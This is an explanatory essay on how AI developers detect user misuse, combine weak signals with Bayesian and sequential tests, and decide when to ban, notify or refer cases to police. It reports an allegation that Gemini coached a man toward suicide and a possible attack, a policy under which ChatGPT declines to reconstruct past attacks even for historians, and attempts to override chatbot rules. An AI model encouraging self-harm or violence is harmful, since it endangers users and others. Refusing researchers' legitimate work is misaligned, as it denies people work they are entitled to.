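# Turning Early Warnings of AI Misuse into Timely Action

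## What counts as an early warning, and the steps from warning to action

An early warning of AI misuse is a judgement that someone may be about to use an AI system to hurt other people. Misuse means deliberate use by a person, such as planning an attack, running a fraud, breaking into computer networks or working on a weapon. It excludes accidents and any damage an AI system does that no user wanted. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, often hold the first evidence because people type their plans into a chatbot.

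Passing such evidence to the police is a new practice that is growing fast. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was sending the police roughly 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. It sent more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Rijo reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

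### Signals and warnings

A signal is one observation that makes misuse somewhat more likely. It need not be convincing by itself, and most signals aren't.

The simplest kind of early warning comes from a single conversation. Darren Zhou, a financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT about his former girlfriend, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month," according to investigative records quoted in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*.

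Looking at linked accounts together can reveal misuse that no single request would. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that asked for code to automate log-ins, lists of usernames and help formatting worksheets. A marketing firm might ask for the same things, but these accounts were also writing social media posts in the voices of invented Americans and Chinese immigrants. Taken together, the requests pointed to a covert influence operation.

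An employee's worry is also a signal, in addition to whatever the software flagged. Staff at OpenAI debated whether to report a Texas teenager who had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded photographs of himself with a gun and a map of the building. According to Mint, the company's leaders decided against it, and the employees know of no violence by him since.

Tips also come from outside the AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from the messaging service WhatsApp and ended with bans on a network of accounts in Cambodia running romance and investment scams.

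A test can also produce a signal, though about a model rather than a person. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with hardened defences. Both broke in on every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), while an older model failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were monitoring the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better start than intended. So the result shows that such a model could help an attacker.

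A warning exists once somebody has looked at one or more signals and concluded that harm may be coming. The observations above are not yet warnings. The teenager might have been writing fiction, and the usernames might have been for a newsletter. A warning about a person or thing that poses no danger is a false alarm, and false alarms can harm people. OpenAI has pointed out, for example, that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families.

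### The chain from detection to learning

Turning a signal into a useful response takes several steps, usually done by different people: detecting, combining, judging, deciding, passing on, acting and, afterwards, learning.

Software does most of the detecting. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text or behaviour into categories such as "threat" and "harmless"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. Victims, other companies and government testers find things that no classifier inside one product can detect.

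Threat investigators combine signals by tracing a person or group across accounts and over time. Other companies can supply information they lack. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI says it used a public report by its rival Anthropic to connect an influence operation to an actor it had disrupted the year before. A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company failed to follow through on an internal flag and an outside tip about the same man. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's tools had flagged her stalker's account over "mass casualty weapons", that a human reviewer restored his access after a brief suspension, and that the company never followed up when she wrote in with evidence of abuse. How much weight each signal deserves depends on the base rate of the danger and the signal's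 likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of all users or cases in which the danger is real, whether or not there is a signal. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the signal appears when the danger is real than when it is not.

Human reviewers then judge the flagged cases. At OpenAI, they read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or escalate it, which means passing it to someone with more authority or expertise inside the same organisation. Escalated cases get a deeper investigation against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones.

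Someone then has to decide what to do with the result, and the most serious decision is whether to make a referral, which means handing the case to an outside body, usually the police. An organisation's referral threshold is the level of evidence it requires to do this. OpenAI sets its threshold at an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Executives and lawyers tend to make the final decision. At the 2025 meeting that Mint describes, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria. The investigators wanted far more referrals, while the lawyers wanted more privacy for users.

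A referral may pass through several organizations before it reaches anyone who can respond in person. OpenAI reported Zhou to the FBI, which tipped off the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and gave it two months of his chat history, according to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*. Deputies checked on the woman and arrested Zhou.

Different organisations can act on a warning in different ways. A company can close an account at once, but the person can carry on elsewhere. Police can visit, search and arrest. Regulators can demand information or changes from a company where the law lets them. A government agency can tell potential victims to prepare, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did after the test on the simulated network, when it urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A pre-agreed trigger, a condition that sets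 off a named action without further debate, can speed up any of these responses. OpenAI came close to having one in August 2026. It had published danger thresholds for its models in 2023, and after tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the top threshold for cyberattacks. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after reaching that conclusion.

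The last step, learning from past events, is easy to skip. These events include near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not, and serious incidents, which a law or code requires AI developers to report. The definition of a serious incident varies by law. Companies can use both kinds of event to adjust their classifiers and thresholds, while regulators and government institutes are better placed to compare cases across companies.

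### The lead-time condition

Lead time is the time between the first usable signal and the harm. A warning can prevent the harm only if the delays at every step up to and including action add up to less than that. Write L for the lead time and d for the delay at each step:

d(detect) + d(combine) + d(judge) + d(decide) + d(pass on) + d(act) < L

Learning isn't counted in the sum because it happens afterwards. The idea that decision-makers need time both to make a decision and to carry it out is an old one in military intelligence. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study for the US intelligence community, lists it as one of seven principles of warning.

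In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot how quickly fire would spread through his former employer's warehouse and when the night guard leaves. He sets the fire 21 days later.

| Step | What happens | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A classifier flags the conversation | 1 | 1 |
| Combine | An investigator finds the man's second account | 4 | 5 |
| Judge | Reviewers read both accounts and call the threat credible | 3 | 8 |
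| Decide | Lawyers and an executive approve a referral | 6 | 14 |
| Pass on | National police receive the file and send it to the local force | 5 | 19 |
| Act | Officers trace the man and visit him | 4 | 23 |

The officers arrive two days after the fire, though nobody in the table was egregiously slow. A perfect classifier with no delay would have saved one day, and the officers would still have arrived too late. Cutting the executive decision from six days to two would have brought them there on day 19, before the fire. Skipping the search for a second account would have done the same, but the reviewers would then have had only half the evidence and might well have dismissed the case.

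Nobody knows L before the man strikes, so the sensible aim is to make the chain shorter than as many of the possible lead times as one can. Suppose he is equally likely to strike at any moment in the 40 days after his first question. A 23-day chain would finish before he strikes 42.5 per cent of the time, and a 19-day chain 52.5 per cent.

The cut-off is also less sharp than the inequality suggests. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), an article on why intelligence warnings fail, discusses a critical point after which a warning becomes less and less useful, because defences take time to mobilise. The last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, when effective military action may no longer have been feasible. In the warehouse case, a late warning might still have left time to evacuate the building.

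Zhou's case shows how little time there can be to act on a warning. The FBI's tip reached the sheriff's office six days before the arrest on 29 May. If he wrote "by the end of this month" in May, deputies arrested him about two days before his deadline. If he wrote it in March or April, the deadline had already passed without an attack.

### Where the chain breaks

Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School divide warning failures into two types in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a collection of case studies (reviewed for the CIA's journal by Proctor, 2025). In a Type A failure, the intelligence service fails to detect the threat or to communicate a warning. In a Type B failure, decision-makers receive the warning but do not act on it.

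KCSI's *Born to warn*, an essay by the two editors, has examples that fit each type. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence had information on training assaults against replicas of Israeli bases, yet its military intelligence chief admitted that the service had failed to warn. This Type A case shows that a service can have plenty of signals and still produce no warning. The Type B example is from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when American leaders mistrusted their intelligence services and ignored what they were told about the spread of the virus in China.

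Type B failures, in which someone already holds a warning but nobody acts on it in time, make up the warning–response gap. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues, who study armed conflict, blame not only disbelief or cowardice but also ambiguous mandates and unclear triggers. They add that the cause is sometimes purely logistical, because nobody able to respond quickly is in place.

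The two types fit an intelligence service reporting to a government better than they fit an AI company, because the company both gives and receives warnings. Its investigators warn its executives, who then choose whether to warn the police. The same failure can therefore be of either type, depending on whose position you consider. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, some OpenAI reviewers wanted to alert the Canadian authorities before the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, but the leadership chose not to. This was a Type B failure for the reviewers and a Type A failure for the police, who got no warning from the company.

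Ikani objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. Her typology has three dimensions: analytical (whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time), process (whether the warning reached the right people) and political (whether those people were receptive). She gives a warning one of five grades on each dimension (full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure or complete failure) and applies the typology to three cases.

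| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference, US election of 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Annexation of Crimea, EU | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The American case is the best example of her point, because the analysis was right from the start and better analysts would have changed nothing. Dutch intelligence had penetrated a Russian hacking group and told the US National Security Agency in 2015 what it saw. The agency told the FBI that summer. In September an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee, and the switchboard put him through to a general help desk. He later reached an employee, who doubted that he was from the FBI. Full cooperation began in June 2016, and WikiLeaks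 published 20,000 emails in July.

Ikani chose the three cases as illustrations, so they cannot show how often each segment fails, and the grades are one scholar's reading of 23 public documents. Good grades in two segments do not make up for a bad one in the third, because Ikani says success needs all three. The typology is useful because an organisation can use it to identify which segment to fix. Ikani's later paper for the NATO Defense College, *Heed the warning* (2026), grades three more cases and recommends rapid after-action reviews.

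Such reviews are subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. OpenAI's leaders made the same decision about the Texas teenager as they had made before Tumbler Ridge. Yet the Tumbler Ridge decision led to seven lawsuits and a public apology, while hardly anyone has heard of the Texas one. Ikani cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that judging decisions by their results ignores that people "may be right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ones."

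The bias also works against warnings that succeed. If the police step in and nothing happens, the threat looks in retrospect as though it was never real. Nobody can say what Zhou would have done. Grønning and Stenslie argue in KCSI's essay that a success mistaken for a false alarm can make intelligence services more timid about the next warning and decision-makers slower to believe it. Reviewers can partly guard against the bias by writing down, on the day they decide, what they knew and how likely they thought the harm was. Any later review can also help by examining a sample of the cases that came to nothing along with the one that made the news.

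## How weak signals are combined

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic study of a warning lost among other information. Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, examined what American officials knew before the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941 and found plenty of signals. She concluded that the officials lost the relevant signals among "a plethora of irrelevant ones" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009), which she called noise. Some of the noise pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and the useful signals were scattered among several agencies (Wohlstetter, 1962).

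The signals were also ambiguous at the time. Messages that later looked like unmistakable warnings of an air raid on Hawaii fitted other explanations, and officials had good evidence for each of these wrong explanations.

An AI company faces the same problem with far more noise. Hundreds of millions of people may use its chatbot, and many of them ask about weapons and murder because they are following the news or writing a thriller. Reviewers need a way to judge how strongly each signal indicates misuse, and how strongly several do together.

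### The base-rate problem

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning an attack. A detector flags 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 45 planners and about 500,000 harmless people, so a flagged user has roughly a 1 in 11,000 chance of being a planner.

This would be an excellent detector by most standards. But at five minutes per flag, reviewing every flag once would take about 42,000 hours, or about 23 years of full-time work for one person. Catching more planners would barely help, since even a perfect catch rate would add only five people. Cutting the rate of false flags to 0.01 per cent would remove 450,000 harmless people from review.

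Real detectors can flag far more often than this one. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports on a word list and a moderation classifier that looked for abuse of chatbots and attempts to override their rules. One or both flagged 4.96 per cent of users' messages. Many of those flags were correct, and the messages came from a setting that attracts sexual role-play and rule-breaking, so this isn't a false-flag rate for ordinary users. But a tenth of that rate, applied to 500 million people, would still produce about 2.5 million flags.

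### Multiplying the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the exact way to update a probability on new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the signals = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Each LR is a signal's likelihood ratio. The starting odds are 50 planners to about 500 million others, or 1 to 10 million. The detector's likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.001 = 900. Suppose reviewers also look for two signals: the user asks when a particular building is busiest, and the user asks how long the police take to get there. Half of the planners and 0.5 per cent of harmless users ask each question, so each has a likelihood ratio of 100.

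| Signals so far | Odds | Probability | Planners left | Harmless users left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0000001 | 0.00001% | 50 | 500 million |
| Detector (900) | 0.00009 | 0.009% | 45 | 500,000 |
| Asks about the building (100) | 0.009 | 0.9% | 22.5 | 2,500 |
| Asks about the police (100) | 0.9 | 47% | 11.25 | 12.5 |

Together, the three signals have raised the probability from 1 in 10 million to almost 1 in 2, though none is close to convincing by itself. Reviewers now have about 24 people to look at.

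A company that insisted on all three signals would also miss 39 of the 50 planners. A company using Bayes' rule doesn't need all three, because a missing signal also has a likelihood ratio. Half of the planners never ask about the police, compared with 99.5 per cent of harmless users, so not asking only halves the odds that a user is a planner. A different signal, such as a tip from a frightened relative, could easily make up for that.

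### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying in this way is correct only if the signals are independent within each group. A harmless user who shows one signal must be just as likely to show the next as other harmless users are, and the same must hold among planners.

This condition fails for crime novelists. Writing one book can lead a novelist to describe a shooting, ask when a building is busiest and ask about the police, so all three signals have the same innocent cause. Suppose that one in ten of the 500,000 harmless people whom the detector flagged is writing crime fiction, and that these writers ask each of the two questions half the time, just as planners do. Then 12,500 of those 50,000 writers will show all three signals, as will about 11 planners and 11 other harmless users. The chance that any one of these people is a planner is about 1 in 1,100, compared with the 47 per cent given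 by simple multiplication.

The remedy is to ask how much each signal adds to those already in hand:

LR of signal 2, given signal 1 = P(signal 2 | planner, signal 1) / P(signal 2 | harmless, signal 1)

In the example, the ratio for the question about the building drops from 100 to about 9. Almost everyone left in the pile is a novelist, so the ratio for the question about the police drops to 1.1, which makes that question nearly worthless.

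According to TechCentral.ie, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology cannot reliably tell a writer planning a fictional murder from a person planning a real one. He argues that only patterns across several sessions can identify a credible threat. That seems right but incomplete, because writing a novel also takes many sessions. Looking at more sessions helps if they show the user doing something a novelist would have little reason to do, such as buying a weapon or naming a former colleague.

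Repeated flags can also come from copied messages. In the study of chatbot abuse, 37.4 per cent of flagged messages were exact duplicates of earlier flagged ones. The category for attempts to override a chatbot's rules had 6,403 flags but only 2,199 distinct texts. The study also compared a word list for directed abuse with a harassment classifier. Of the messages that either one flagged, both flagged only about 7 per cent. If each detector is reasonably accurate, agreement between two such different ones is stronger evidence than a second flag from the same one.

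*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) uses a Bayesian model that accounts for signals with shared causes, and applies it to the days before Pearl Harbor. The US Navy intercepted no radio transmissions that it could attribute to the Japanese carriers after 26 November 1941. On 1 December, naval intelligence still placed the carriers in home waters. The model treats each further half-day of silence as a signal, with an assumed probability of 80 per cent if the carriers were at home or far out in the open ocean, and 50 per cent if they were near a target.

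The Navy got all these reports of silence from the same two listening stations, however, and if neither station was working, twenty reports would be no more informative than one. The model therefore starts with a 70 per cent chance that one station works and a 90 per cent chance that the other does. After every report, it updates both figures and its estimate of where the fleet is.

Even so, by 6 December the model's estimate of the chance of an attack on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, was only 2.5 per cent over the following week. By the model's calculations, an alert for Oahu was already warranted on 2 December, because the assumed harm from a surprise attack there was so great. Blum and Paté-Cornell chose the values for that harm from their own sense of history. They call the exercise illustrative, and it can't show that a better method would have saved the fleet.

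### Adding up evidence over time

Signals about a user arrive one at a time, and after each one a reviewer can act, dismiss the case or wait. The mathematician Abraham Wald devised a rule for such choices during the Second World War, the sequential probability ratio test. It works with logarithms, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. After each new observation x, the tester updates a running score that starts at zero:

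S(n) = S(n−1) + log [ P(xₙ | danger) / P(xₙ | no danger) ]

The tester chooses two error rates beforehand. One, α, is the chance of raising the alarm over a harmless person, and the other, β, is the chance of dismissing a dangerous one. These set two bounds, to a close approximation:

upper bound = log [ (1 − β) / α ]

lower bound = log [ β / (1 − α) ]

If the score reaches the upper bound, the tester raises the alarm. If it falls to the lower bound, the tester dismisses the case. Anywhere in between, the tester waits for the next observation. With α at 1 per cent and β at 10 per cent, the bounds are 4.50 and −2.29 in natural logarithms, and a case might run like this:

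| Week | Likelihood ratio of the week's activity | Log | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.79 | 1.79 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.10 | Wait |
| 3 | 20 | 3.00 | 4.09 | Wait |
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 4.79 | Raise the alarm |

The activity in week 4 was barely suspicious and mattered only because of the three weeks before it. Wald's test is valuable when lead time is short because it requires fewer observations on average than any other test with the same error rates, provided that the likelihood ratios are correct and the observations are independent.

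An α of 1 per cent might suit a few hundred people already under suspicion, but across 500 million users it would produce 5 million false alarms. To do as well as the three signals in the earlier example, the company would need an α of 1 in 10 million, which would give 45 real alarms and about 50 false ones. Lowering α this far raises the upper bound from 4.50 to 16.0.

Wald's test also assumes that a person has been either dangerous or harmless from the start. Someone who asked a chatbot for recipes for a year and began planning an attack last month fits neither description. The statistician E. S. Page published a test for such changes in 1954, the cumulative-sum test, with factory quality control in mind. It differs from Wald's in one respect, which is that the score can never fall below zero:

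C(n) = max [ 0, C(n−1) + log LR(n) ], with an alarm when C(n) reaches h

Suppose a user has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 in each of the first 50 weeks and 6 in each of the next three. A plain sum of the log ratios would be −34.7 after the first 50 weeks and still −29.3 three weeks later. The cumulative-sum score stays at zero for the first 50 weeks, then rises to 1.79, 3.58 and 5.38. With h set at 5, the alarm is triggered in the third of those later weeks.

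Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. A standard result is that a harmless user will set off a false alarm at most once in eʰ observations on average. With h at 5, that is once in 148 weeks, which could still mean more than 3 million false alarms a week across 500 million users. Raising h to 16 lowers that upper limit to about 56 a week. But the user in the example would then take nine weeks to set off the alarm instead of three, which shortens the lead time by six weeks.

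### How AI companies combine signals

The methods OpenAI and Anthropic describe publicly are less formal than these tests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains how the company links warning signs within a long conversation and across separate ones. For rare high-risk cases, a model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time.

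OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that imitated dangerous situations. Where the user might harm others, safe replies rose by 16 per cent in long single conversations and by 52 per cent across several conversations. For suicide and self-harm, the gains were 50 and 39 per cent. The company gives no starting rates, so it is hard to judge how good the results are. The tests measured how well ChatGPT replied, not how many dangerous users the company found. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in one could affect every later conversation that draws on it.

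In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) compared three methods of detecting misuse, using 336 simulated user histories. In each method, an AI model did the judging.

| Method | Attacks caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judge the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet: list what the user has obtained across all sessions | 75.0% | About 95% |

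For Magnet, experts break each type of attack into the components it requires. A model then checks which components the chatbot supplied in each session, and the system keeps one list of them per user. It flags the user when the list covers a set share of the components of any one attack. Each component counts only once, so repeated requests don't inflate the result. Most of the improvement in the table comes from looking at the sessions together, and the choice between the two methods of doing so matters much less.

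The share of flags that are correct would not stay this high among real users. The published figures are consistent with a test set of 168 attacks and 168 other histories, where Magnet would have wrongly flagged six of the other histories, or 3.6 per cent. At the same rate, 500 million users would produce about 18 million false flags. The true rate might be much lower, because some of the 168 other histories were failed attacks, which look more suspicious than ordinary use.

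Companies also link accounts. OpenAI extends a ban to the same user's other accounts, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes linking on a much larger scale. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, and Anthropic says three Chinese AI companies did this without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical request just asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic connected the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of variations on the same prompts. It caught one campaign while it was still running. One person planning one attack may leave only a handful of traces to compare, far fewer than an operation with 16 million exchanges.

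A points score is another way to combine signals. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Each account could receive up to 35 points for the threat the person posed, 35 for how far the model could help and 30 for the actual or potential impact. The number of different attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). The most common techniques were about as frequent among the lowest-risk accounts as among the highest-risk ones. A few rarer techniques, such as stealing stored passwords from a machine already under the attacker's control, were three to five times as common among the riskiest accounts as among all 832.

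Those multiples only help to rank people whom Anthropic had already banned, although they resemble likelihood ratios. To judge an unknown user by such a request, an analyst would also need to know how often legitimate security testers make it.

### Looking for patterns in private conversations

Anthropic's Clio system (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) looks for suspicious patterns across many users without requiring staff to read everyone's conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, which it uses to group similar descriptions into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and a summary. Clio drops clusters that come from too few accounts, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known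 topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy protections when it uses the tool to catch misuse. It skips the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Staff review suspicious clusters before the company acts on them. In one case, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them.

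Even the fully protected version carries some risk, and Tamkin and colleagues offer test results rather than a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such summaries.

Clio has also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had a second model score conversations for concern and looked for clusters where its scores differed from the detectors' results. The detectors had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, as well as the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had also missed many conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes, flagging only 31 per cent of them.

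Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that investigators used Clio, classifiers and hierarchical summarization to find and ban accounts. In hierarchical summarization, a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can see a pattern without reading every exchange. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues call it early research in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*.

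Clio detects patterns that recur across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. It would probably not find any of the 50 planners in the earlier example unless they were working together.

### Thirty-eight flags on one account

In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, sued Google over his son's suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), the suit alleges that two months of conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini, led Gavalas to scout a possible "mass casualty attack" before he killed himself. The legal scholar Anat Lior writes that the suit also alleges Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and never restricted it. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* describes these as "sensitive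 query" flags related to self-harm and violence. Google says in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had made clear to him that it was an AI, and that the company designs it not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm.

If the allegation is true, Google's system counted 38 flags, but nobody assessed them together. The strength of their combined evidence is hard to judge from the number alone, because it depends on whether the flags were independent. Suppose each flag was weak, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If all 38 were independent, together they would multiply the odds of danger by nearly five million, but if they all came from one long role-play, the last 37 might add almost nothing.

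Someone would have had to read the conversations to find out which it was. If the flags had come at an even pace, a rule that sent an account to a human reviewer after its fifth flag would have led to that review within about five days. Whether such a rule would be practical for Google depends on how many harmless accounts also collect five flags.

### Unknown ratios and unequal errors

These calculations need likelihood ratios, and good ones hardly exist for planned violence. A company can measure how often a signal appears among harmless users because it has millions of them. It also needs to know how often the signal appears among people planning violence, but confirmed cases are very rare. If a company had ten confirmed cases and its detector flagged nine, the detector's true catch rate could plausibly be anything from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

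Errors in the ratios also multiply. If each of the three ratios in the earlier example were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the true figure could be 10 per cent or 88 per cent instead of 47 per cent. Reporting such a figure to the nearest percentage point therefore overstates its precision.

The confirmed cases are also a skewed sample. They mostly involve people whom a company caught or who made the news, so a detector trained on them will be best at finding similar people. Guru and colleagues, for example, selected their 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail about what those users had done.

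A good ratio can also go out of date. Investigators used to treat technical sophistication as a sign that a government was behind a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because AI now gives lone criminals abilities that once required a skilled team.

Signals may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. According to TechCentral.ie, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warns that biases in training data could lead monitoring tools to flag minority groups disproportionately. This is a warning rather than a measurement, but the effect could be large. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of most users but 0.3 per cent of people who write in a particular dialect. For those people its likelihood ratio is 300 instead of 900. If a second signal has the same flaw, a reviewer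 who applies the company-wide ratios to both will overstate the odds of misuse ninefold. Combining signals is supposed to protect harmless people from a single bad flag, but in this case it would make things worse for them.

To find such a bias, a company has to compare false-flag rates between groups, so it needs to know which group each user belongs to. Few users would want a chatbot company to keep a record of their religion or ethnicity. Language is easier because the company can identify it from the text. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio in several languages and found that it remained accurate. They also found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation.

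## Deciding when a warning justifies action

Suppose a company combines its signals and estimates a 1 per cent chance that a user is planning a school shooting. The user is almost certainly harmless, but few parents would want the company to ignore a 1 per cent chance of a shooting at their child's school. What it should do depends on how much an intervention would hurt a harmless person, how bad the attack would be and how likely the intervention is to stop it.

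### The decision rule

Write p for the probability that the danger is real, c for the cost of acting against a harmless person, H for the harm and e for the chance that acting prevents it. If the company does nothing, its expected loss is the chance of an attack times the harm. If it acts, it may hurt a harmless person, and the attack may happen anyway:

loss from doing nothing = pH

loss from acting = (1 − p)c + p(1 − e)H

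Acting is better when the second figure is smaller than the first. Taking p(1 − e)H from both leaves (1 − p)c < peH, and solving for p gives the rule:

act when p > c / (c + eH)

Suppose an attack would be 1,000 times as bad as a police visit to a harmless person, and a visit has a one in five chance of preventing it. A visit is then justified if the probability of an attack is above 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent. At that threshold, the company would be wrong about 200 times for each time it was right.

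That is far below what most people would call strong evidence. But a company that required a better than even chance before acting would be treating a visit to a harmless person as a fifth as bad as the attack itself.

Nobody knows these three numbers with any precision. Making c ten times larger, or H or e ten times smaller, raises the threshold to about 4.8 per cent. People can easily argue about thresholds for a long time without noticing that they disagree about one of these inputs. A visit can mean a polite conversation on the doorstep or armed officers at the home of someone in a psychotic episode, and c differs enormously between the two. The value of e depends on lead time, and falls to zero if the officers arrive after the attack.

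The rule also works with odds, and action is justified when they exceed c/(eH), which is 0.005 here. In the earlier example of 50 planners among 500 million users, a user who had only set off the detector had odds of 0.00009, far too low for a police visit. If the user also asked when a particular building was busiest, the odds rose to 0.009, which is high enough to justify a visit.

The rule leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. The best reason to ask whether a threat is imminent is to learn how long the company can safely wait. But a lack of imminence is a poor reason to dismiss a case, because a plan to attack next spring can be just as credible, and it gives the police more time to prevent the attack.

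### A ladder of responses

A company can take less drastic steps than calling the police, and these should have much lower thresholds. The table applies the rule to six steps, with H set at 1,000. The values of c and e are invented, so only the general pattern matters.

| Step | c | e | Act when the chance of danger exceeds about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review by a person | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
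| Limits on what the chatbot will answer | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Temporary pause of the account | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Ban | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 in 500 |
| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 in 330 |
| Referral to the police | 1 | 0.2 | 1 in 200 |

A review cannot stop an attack by itself, so its e is the chance that it leads to a later step that does. It can also spare people that later step. In the earlier example, about 2,500 harmless users had set off the detector and asked about a building. If a reviewer checked whether each user who had done both had also asked how long the police take to arrive, the odds of being a planner would drop to 0.0045 for those who hadn't, just under the threshold for a referral. Nearly all of the harmless users would then avoid a police visit, but so would 11 planners.

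OpenAI is building most of these steps into ChatGPT. When recent chats contain warning signs of violence, the chatbot will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). It will also be able to end a chat in which someone is fixating on seriously hurting another person. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Some limits apply without any warning sign. ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks for anyone, including historians and journalists, whatever their age or reason for asking.

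Offering help is another small step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use a startup called ThroughLine to direct users at risk of self-harm or domestic violence to crisis support, and The Express Tribune (2026) reports that ThroughLine is exploring a similar service for violent extremism.

A ban is harder to place on the ladder. It costs the company almost nothing and the user can appeal, but it also stops the company from monitoring someone it has just judged dangerous. If a company bans someone for planning violence and tells nobody, as OpenAI did with the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, it removes one source of help for the attack but also loses its own best source of further warnings.

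Telling a parent avoids involving the police, but how well it works depends heavily on the parent. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence. A parent can lock up a gun within the hour, faster than any police force could. But a parent can also be violent or be the intended victim. In April, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact to be notified when they may need support.

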